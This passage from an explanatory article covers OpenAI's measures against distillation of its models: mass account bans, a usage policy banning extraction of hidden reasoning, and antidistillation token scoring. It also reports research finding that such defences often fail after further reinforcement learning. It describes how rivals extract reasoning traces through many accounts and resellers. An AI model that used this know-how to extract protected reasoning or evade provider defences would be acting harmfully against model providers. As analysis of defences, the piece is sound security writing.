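### Bans and the new usage policy

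OpenAI also looks for groups of related accounts and bans them together. webindia123 reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer. These numbers measure effort more than success, since they would rise if OpenAI got better at finding distillers or if there were more distillers to find.

Fast bans work much better if opening an account is slow or expensive. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. At the lowest rate limit for GPT-4.1, a customer using Xint's method could have read out about one 10,000-token trace a minute, or only 120 in two hours, but 10,000 accounts could have collected 1.2 million in that time. OpenAI also shares signs of distillation campaigns with other providers, which may stop a banned group from moving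 to another one.

OpenAI's revised usage policy took effect on 20 November, the same day OpenAI published its defences. The policy explicitly forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning. It also forbids using OpenAI's models or their outputs to create training data, set tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data for an AI meant to replace OpenAI's own. These rules cover distillation that hiding the reasoning cannot prevent. They apply even to people who do the work for someone else and never train a model themselves.

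Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need advance approval, but software companies that only build the models into their own products do not. The rule seems aimed at a real weakness, since Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude from resellers.

A rival that already uses stolen cards and false names won't obey a new policy. The policy should have more effect on resellers and contractors with something to lose, and it gives OpenAI clearer grounds for closing their accounts. The wording could also worry people doing legitimate work. A researcher who extracts reasoning to study a model's honesty would presumably still need an exemption, such as the one a bug bounty programme can provide.

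### Making visible text harder to learn from

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that technology could solve distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The campaign against OpenAI peaked the next day. Most of the defences introduced since then protect text that customers never see. Some researchers are working on antidistillation, which alters the output customers receive so that people can still use it but a student model learns less from it.

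One way to do this is to change how the teacher chooses each token. Normally it favours tokens with a high probability p. An antidistillation method could instead use a score such as:

score = log p + λd

Here d estimates how much a token would harm a student trained on it, and λ sets how strongly that harm counts. If λ is zero, the model writes normally. If λ is small, the model mostly chooses between wordings that were already about equally likely, favoring the one a student would learn less from. A large λ may harm the student more, but it may also make the text wrong or strange for honest customers.

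The teacher's owner also has to estimate d without knowing which student a rival will train. And if altered text looks unusual, a rival can discard it or have another model rewrite it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem with a form of antidistillation that accounts for how easily someone could detect it.

OpenAI would most naturally use such a method on its reasoning summaries and answers. Altering the raw reasoning would make a leak less valuable, but it would also interfere with the text OpenAI wants to monitor.

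A more serious objection is that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a rival could keep training the student. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that some defences that looked effective at that point failed after further reinforcement learning. Similarly, in OpenAI's experiment, the summary student's large deficit on SEC-bench Pro shrank to 20% after reinforcement learning.

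Javaheri and colleagues report that simple attacks, using data that current APIs readily provide, improved student models' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it lets a rival reconstruct the reasoning approximately. OpenAI's results give less cause for pessimism, because raw reasoning kept an advantage of 8 to 10 points at the largest budget. The kind of task may explain the difference. Approximate reasoning could be enough for a mathematics problem but omit something important from a long attempt to exploit a software flaw.

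Javaheri and colleagues suggest that batch-level defences, which consider many outputs together, could work better than those that consider one output at a time. A single solved problem teaches a student model almost nothing, and a provider has no good reason to withhold it, but a hundred thousand solved problems are a training set. To treat them as a training set, the provider would have to recognise that they were going to the same distiller, even if thousands of accounts had each asked for only a few.
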